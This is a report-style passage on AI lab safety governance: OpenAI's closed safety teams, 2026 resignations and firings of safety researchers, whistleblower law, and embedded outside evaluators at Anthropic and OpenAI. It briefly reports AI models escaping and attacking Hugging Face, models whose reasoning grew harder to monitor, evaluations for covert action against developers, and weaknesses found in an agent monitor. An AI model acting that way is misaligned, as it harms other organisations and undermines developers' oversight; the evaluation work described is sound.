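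## Safety researchers who stay, resign or are dismissed

A safety team can object to a dangerous model only if the team still exists when the model is developed. Since 2023, OpenAI has set up at least four teams to prepare for very capable AI. It closed one after ten months and had closed two more by February 2026. The Financial Times reported that it disbanded the fourth in July 2026, though OpenAI denies this.

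### Four teams at OpenAI

| Team | Announced | Task | Resources promised | Closed | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | Work out within four years how to control AI much cleverer than people | A fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then | May 2024 | Other research teams; co-leader Jan Leike joined Anthropic |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | Assess and limit catastrophic risks from new models | None published | July 2026, which OpenAI disputes | Existing teams, divided by subject |
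| AGI Readiness | No public date | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AI as capable as people | None published | October 2024 | Other teams; its leader, Miles Brundage, left |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Explain the company's mission to staff and the public | None published | February 2026 | Other teams; its leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist and had left by August |

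Superalignment was the only one of these teams with a public promise of resources, and OpenAI does not seem to have kept it. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never received the fifth it was promised. When he left, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

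OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. If the total doubled every year, that amount would be 1.25% of it by July 2027. OpenAI published no figures that would let outsiders check how much the team received.

Weeks after closing Superalignment, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, pointed out that chief executive Sam Altman would lead the new body after dismantling the old one. Altman left the committee that September. In July, OpenAI had moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of Preparedness, to another job. A former senior employee quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* said that Mądry had at one point been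 the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

Brundage left in October 2024 on friendlier terms, and Altman commented on a draft of his announcement. But Brundage complained that OpenAI increasingly restricted what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024). He also expected his warnings to carry more weight from a nonprofit, because people often dismiss such warnings as hype when they come from the industry. If he was right, the public is less likely to believe a skeptic inside a company, even though that skeptic has more information than outsiders.

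The dispute over Preparedness is partly about whether "disbanded" is the right word. In TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson says that OpenAI has not disbanded the team and that its leaders for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Nobody disputes that separate senior people now handle these subjects. TNW gives a fair argument for the arrangement: warnings sent to a central team can end up filed without action, whereas specialists who sit with the engineers may get them acted on. OpenAI decided to restrict Astra in August, after the reported closure, so it could evidently still reach an unwelcome conclusion about its own model.

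The management above these specialists has changed too. OpenAI's head of safety left in July 2026, and *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. A conflict between a launch date and a safety test is visible to others when two executives hold those jobs, but one person holding both may settle it before anyone else hears of it.

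### Counting the departures

Lists of departing safety researchers mean little without the number who stayed. The best-known estimate that includes both comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. That August he estimated that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of very capable AI and that about 16 remained, a loss of about 47%, mostly within the year.

The investment firm SignalFire, which tracks careers through public profiles, estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's employees stay at least two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic. By Kokotajlo's count, almost half of the safety group left within a year, a much higher rate than a third of the workforce leaving within two. But Kokotajlo was a critic counting former colleagues from memory, the group was small, and the year was unusually turbulent. No lab seems to have published the turnover of its safety staff alongside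 that of its other staff, though its personnel department could compile the figures quickly.

People outside safety research leave too. TNW cites Business Insider's count of twelve executives who had left OpenAI by August 2026, including the chief revenue officer and the former finance chief. Rapid growth can also make turnover look higher than it is. When David Robinson resigned in October 2026, he wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. In a company that doubled in size every year, only about 9% of staff would have been there that long even if nobody had ever left.

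### Resignations in 2026

In February, several researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and other crises. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay that objected to advertising in ChatGPT. News reports often grouped these departures together, but the researchers had different complaints, and Hitzig's was as much about the business as the technology.

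The resignation with the most visible effect was that of Jacob Coxon, whose job was to help make models more capable rather than to criticise. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. On 7 September he announced that he was leaving Anthropic and that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

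Two people still at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science and had co-written the internal critique of its 2025 sabotage report, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

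Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the city council's speaker had asked him to testify while members considered a package of AI bills.

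Robinson was closer to an embedded skeptic. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing products and improving the safeguards when something goes wrong. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted the kind of care that people take at nuclear plants.

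OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. It had tightened its controls that summer, but mostly after its models had escaped, which is the pattern Robinson criticized. His essay would be stronger evidence about how much power his job gave him if readers knew what changes he had requested while he was there and how often the company agreed.

### Three dismissals

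On 1 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) linked the allegations to work involving an outside evaluation organisation and noted that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

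Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear policy violations, but gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR. In a later statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

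The three answered on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and say they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They describe three rather different situations:

- Korbak followed the policies on outside contacts as they stood, while the company was still writing new ones for an investigation without precedent.
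- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning readable to humans. He says that he consulted his managers, believed senior people supported the work, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's e-mail for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

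Much of this should be possible to check. Wang's request to the IT department should have left a record, and METR has its side of the correspondence with Korbak. If OpenAI had a written policy that he broke, it could publish the policy and the date it took effect. The researchers said the rules were still being written. If so, an innocent mistake is somewhat more likely, but the researchers may also be unable to point to a rule that allowed what they did.

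OpenAI had fired a safety researcher over outside contacts before, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team in April 2024 after an alleged leak. By his own account, discussed in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had sent a safety planning document to three outside researchers for comment, with the sensitive parts removed, as colleagues commonly did. The resemblance to Balesni's case is suspicious, but it may be innocent, because safety researchers need to consult outsiders more than most employees do and so have more opportunities to break a confidentiality rule. Testing this would require comparing them with product staff who shared similar material with a business partner, and only OpenAI has those records.

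The dismissals could discourage other skeptics whatever the motive. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers have become afraid to speak, and they worry that OpenAI will use the case to restrict or end its work with METR. They have a stake in the dispute and no longer work at OpenAI. But employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot easily avoid repeating it, and the cautious response is to tell outside evaluators less.

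### Exit agreements and whistleblower law

Until 2024, silence from OpenAI's former employees was poor evidence that they were content, because the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

After Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms in May 2024, Altman apologised, and OpenAI let former employees keep their shares and released most of them from the promise. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, though it had not tied them to shares already earned. It said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. The cause of OpenAI's change is clearer than for most changes described in this report, because the company had kept the terms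 for years and dropped them within days of their publication.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind asked companies for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and for protection for people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law covers mainly illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was legal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for calling OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The lack of detail is a weakness, although people bound by confidentiality agreements can hardly say more without breaking them.

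California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or from using contracts to stop them from reporting it. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep employees who use it informed. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

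Much of what happened in 2026 seems to fall outside these provisions. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so they probably didn't cover Coxon, who did pre-training research. They also protect reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not social media posts or messages to METR. Ruth wouldn't be protected either, because a program that unfairly turns away tenants is not a catastrophe under the law. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had protection since August 2026, but only if the Act covers the conduct they report.

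### The employees' letter

An employee who signs a statement with a thousand others runs less risk than one who objects alone. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack, staff of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. More than 1,100 people signed, and Nolan put the number above 1,300 by September. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI, a minority of its several thousand employees.

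In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. The employees influenced the vocabulary their bosses used, though this does not show that they persuaded them. Korbak and colleagues credit Wang with coining the term "pacing", which the letter popularized, and Amodei later titled an essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

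It is harder to tell what led to the decision itself. Between the letter and Amodei's call, the public had learned how OpenAI's models attacked another company, and Coxon had resigned. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, adds that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. The chief executives also had a commercial reason to prefer a slowdown that binds their competitors, since a company loses much less from that than from slowing down alone. Calling for a slowdown also does not guarantee one. In late August OpenAI was already training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and it resumed frontier training after its second pause.

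There is better evidence that staff influenced OpenAI's political activity. After some researchers openly criticised a political group that favours AI development, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled plans to give it another $25 million. Employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state legislators. OpenAI has since supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. A spokesperson said that the company's positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. But a source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

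Researchers' power comes mainly from being hard to replace. Curi reports that competition for the best researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep such people. This gives the most influence to the researchers who make models more capable. Someone who writes safety reports can also threaten to resign, but the company could probably finish its next model on time without them.

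### Whether to stay

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In their letter, published the same day, the fired researchers instead urged their former colleagues "to keep holding OpenAI to its mission".

One reason to leave is that staying may distort a person's judgment. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, has described motivated reasoning inside the company. Motivated reasoning means starting from the conclusion one wants and then finding arguments for it, usually without noticing. The incentives for it are strong. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Suppose an employee with $5 million in shares thinks that a training run should stop, but stopping it would cut the share price by a fifth. Following that advice would cost the employee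 $1 million. An honest person might still give it, but would probably check the argument for stopping more carefully than the argument for continuing.

Marks's observation that senior staff worry most seems to contradict this, since senior people usually own the most shares. But someone can be realistic about the danger and still reason badly about what to do. An AI company employee who believes AI might kill everyone can live with that belief much more easily if they also believe a less careful company would otherwise get there first. Capture at Anthropic would probably show up in that second belief, and it would be hard to recognise because the belief may also be true. Employees could test themselves by writing down in advance what the company would have to do for them to leave, and showing it to a friend who works elsewhere.

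Korbak and colleagues probably make the strongest published case for staying. They argue that safety researchers inside a lab see the risks first, and call these researchers "a frontline defense". Korbak helped investigate why the reasoning of models like Astra had become harder to monitor, which outsiders could not have done without the company's data. If such researchers all follow Bengio's advice and leave, the company will keep training models and will fill their jobs with people who worry less.

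This argument is much weaker for someone in Coxon's position. Losing a safety researcher makes a lab less able to notice danger, while losing a pre-training researcher makes it less able to build the next model. The lab can expect to replace either researcher, so one departure may have little effect. Still, someone who fears the race has less reason to keep doing work that speeds it up than work that might reveal a problem.

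The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, which removes the people who would have complained most effectively. But managers also take complaints more seriously from someone who might leave. A skeptic who would never resign therefore has less influence than one who might, but resigning ends that influence, at least inside the company.

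Resigning can be the most effective thing a skeptic ever does, though it can also look like a failure of embedding, because the skeptic stops trying to change the project from within and the company loses someone who knew its weaknesses. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign helped end the exit agreements. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees joined outside experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's plan to become a for-profit business, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported. The next month OpenAI announced that its nonprofit parent would keep control. It said it decided this after talks with both attorneys general and civic leaders, so the former employees deserve only part of the credit. They argued from experience that they could have gained only by working at the company.

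Resignations also lose force with repetition. Nolan notes that several researchers had already left AI labs with dramatic warnings. She thought Coxon's case was different because people still at Anthropic confirmed what he said. Readers could have dismissed him as a disappointed employee, or Hubinger's worries as the company's usual way of advertising how powerful its products are, but it was harder to dismiss both at once.

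## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier lab to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to a passage SE Gyges quotes from Amodei's essay, the evaluators would verify that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei cited the precedent of government supervisors who sometimes work in the same offices as a bank's employees, and he committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors. On 12 September Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI.

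Bank supervisors have worked this way for decades, long enough for researchers to study what closeness does to them.

### Supervisors inside banks

American bank examiners have legal powers that no AI evaluator has. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime. If they find unsafe practices, the agency can order the bank to stop, fine it, and ban executives from the industry. Banks fund the agency through compulsory fees, so they can't withhold payment when they dislike the results. Every bank must have a regulator, though it can sometimes switch to a different one by changing its legal form, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007, shortly before it ran into serious trouble.

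These powers don't prevent capture. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its staff had missed so much. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Supervision* (2009), based on interviews with them, described excessive deference to the banks and a habit of seeking consensus that blunted criticism. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," one person told him. Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire and encourage people willing to disagree.

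Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked inside Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. By her account, her superiors pressed her to soften this finding. Her own employer, the New York Fed, dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life reported on in 2014. In the recordings, a senior supervisor who had called one of Goldman's deals "legal but shady" among colleagues raised it only gently with the bank. The New York Fed rejected her allegations, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. One employee's recordings can't show how common such deference was, but they fit what the staff had told Beim.

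Measuring how much an examiner's sympathies matter on average requires comparing different examiners at the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) did this using a rule that makes federal and state examiners take turns on a fixed schedule, which is close to assigning them at random. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and banks failed more often where the states were more lenient. The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were hoping for jobs at local banks. The state examiners seem to have worried more about the local economy.

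Closeness can also improve supervision. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) examines the effects of the OCC closing some of its field offices. Banks that had lost a nearby office paid out more to their owners, borrowed more, and became more likely to fail than similar banks in the same area. The nearby examiners had evidently noticed or deterred something that distant ones didn't. Both findings can be true, since an examiner may need to be near a bank to understand it and still be too sympathetic to its difficulties.

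Even a large team can miss the unit where the problem is. In 2012 The New York Times reported that about 110 examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but none in the unit whose trades were then losing the bank billions of dollars. A Senate investigation later found that JPMorgan had left the trading portfolio out of routine reports to the OCC.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. To try to limit capture, it has long barred inspectors from staying at the same plant for more than seven years. Federal regulations entitle resident inspectors to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and forbid plants from warning their staff that an inspector is coming.

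Rotation requires each new inspector to learn the plant from scratch, and it can't prevent capture higher up in the agency. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant run longer than its technical staff first wanted, largely to save the owner money. Headquarters made that decision, so replacing the resident inspectors wouldn't have changed it.

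### Two pledges and five agreements

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models attacked in July.

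OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations, each with a separate task: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | What it can see | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff do | Anthropic decides which material is sensitive enough to remove |
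| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
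| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers only one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

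OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, which has also signed, companies pledged in the Accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, accepts that the programme may satisfy the Accord but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger promise. A company could meet the Accord's pledge by working with an outside evaluator for six weeks, whereas Altman's promise implies that the evaluator can walk over to an engineer's desk and ask a question. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

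The OpenAI agreements are also short: Apollo's lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce intends to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details. A seven-year limit like the one for nuclear inspectors would make no difference here, because evaluators are currently more likely to leave before they understand the company than to stay until they sympathise with it.

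Most of the published terms on money are strict. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR took no payment for its first long assessment at Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of independence, but few auditors get such an offer from the company they are examining.

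The evaluators' access differs most from an employee's in whom they may talk to. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only with approved employees. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before talking substantively. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, notes that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to interview staff. "They tell you what you're missing," Von Arx said of such interviews. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment.

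If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own evidence, such as a log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from rumours, but asking for confirmation could also identify the engineer. After the firing of METR's contact person in October, cautious engineers may avoid telling evaluators about such incidents.

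Both companies can have material removed from reports. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can redact only material in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls within them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce controls the wording of its report, apart from redactions and the ban on results about internal-only models. The ban matters because the main argument for embedding evaluators was that dangerous behaviour can appear long before a model's release. Transluce will send the unredacted report to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, and can also take disputes about access to the committee.

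A host can end a six-week agreement by letting it expire, so it has little need for a termination clause. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce has kept the right to report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo has already used a similar right. On 4 December, 18 days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might not be able to answer its main questions. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI now took the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Apollo had announced four areas of study, only one of which concerned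 training. Publishing the agreed scope would show who is right. The right to explain limits has served its purpose, because the public has learned of the dispute while the pilot still has months to run, but it doesn't give Apollo any more access.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has finished one long assessment inside a lab, and it began before Amodei's pledge. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI at Anthropic. If each model helps build a better one faster, the company's abilities may outgrow its safety precautions before anyone outside notices.

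The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that is about half a year of work for one person. The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the access was better than METR had expected. METR did not ask for or receive permission to use the unreleased models itself.

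It did get their scores and the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Outsiders normally have only a model's public release date to count from.

The main measurement uses an index that combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. METR estimates that Anthropic's best scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

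That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include and how to treat the difficulty of the tests. Under other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case the scores overstate the recent rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do.

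METR based its judgment on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

Interviewees gave METR mixed explanations. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff used emojis to vote on how much Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12-fold. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

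Even if the staff were right, Anthropic as a whole would not be moving 12 times faster. An experiment might take ten hours to set up and ten hours to run. If AI made the setup 12 times faster, it would take 50 minutes, but the run would still take ten hours. The total would fall from 20 hours to just under 11, so the experiment would finish about 1.8 times faster.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR stressed that the 80% estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's own staff disagree about AI's share.

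### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

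The public statement would have been accurate whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.3, and readers had no way of knowing which it was. They would hardly have guessed from the August report that Anthropic thought it might already have passed a factor of two. Anthropic can fairly reply that it believed its estimate was on the high side, and that METR's headline figure describes October and includes causes other than AI, whereas the August statement was about AI's contribution alone. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, its contribution is still below a factor of two. The disagreement is therefore more about how much of its own uncertainty a company should disclose to the public than about the numbers.

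In its companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes her as saying she thought Anthropic had by then crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

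The assessment is unusually informative about capture because there is some evidence of what the evaluators believed beforehand. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. After eleven weeks among people who think AI is speeding up their work, the team largely agreed with them. It is more likely that the evaluators learned something than that they absorbed their hosts' outlook, because the test scores supported the same conclusion, and that conclusion was less comfortable for Anthropic than its own public wording.

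### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't easily judge this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, these included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of what might slow the company down.

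The remaining test scores are therefore only part of METR's case, and perhaps not the best part. Someone who reads only the public evidence could reasonably reach a lower figure than METR's. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different evaluator might have read it differently. The report left the public relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

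Anthropic said it removed the information because other developers could use it to go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the details were commercially sensitive. This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, because a description of exactly how AI speeds up research at Anthropic would be useful to a competitor and might bring about the race that METR was asked to assess. But for the same reason, labs will nearly always want to hide the evidence on this question.

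In Ruth's case, the equivalent would be a report that her company's program treats every neighbourhood fairly, with the figures for each neighbourhood blacked out. Tenants would have to decide whether to trust the evaluator. A second evaluator with the same access would help, because two groups that can't publish their evidence can still disagree about it in public. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the material itself.

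Earlier in the process, Anthropic also dropped a check midway through. METR had planned to examine how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so there's no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. Still, the check would have covered one of the main things a safety-minded company might be expected to boast about.

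### Did a decision change?

Nobody has shown that METR's assessment changed what Anthropic trained or released. Its clearest effect was on public debate. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build its own successors, and led some people to call for new rules. In the ordering from conversations to public knowledge, the assessment succeeded at the last level, with no visible success at the third.

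An earlier review did lead to a revised document. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the company's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer, 6% of the total, as a "no".

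METR (2026) concluded in May that the evidence was inadequate, and it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. It eventually agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't automate research in important fields. METR published its original review with a second one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report, so readers could see what the company had first written. It also recommended larger, more precise surveys and leading indicators that would give earlier warning. Anthropic's private report included leading indicators by August, though METR's advice may not have been the reason.

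The best evidence of a change to a safeguard comes from OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its AI agents. They found weaknesses in the version that OpenAI was using up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. OpenAI had another strong reason to improve its monitoring, since it had discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, but the testers could add a list of specific weaknesses. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed to repeat the exercise, which would be a good opportunity to check the fixes.

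None of these results required the power to block anything. They suggest that an evaluator gets more done by finding a specific defect than by estimating overall risk, because an engineer can fix a defect the same week.

### Critics and replies

SE Gyges wrote the most thorough attack on the arrangement in September, before METR had published its findings. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR isn't independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also houses some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

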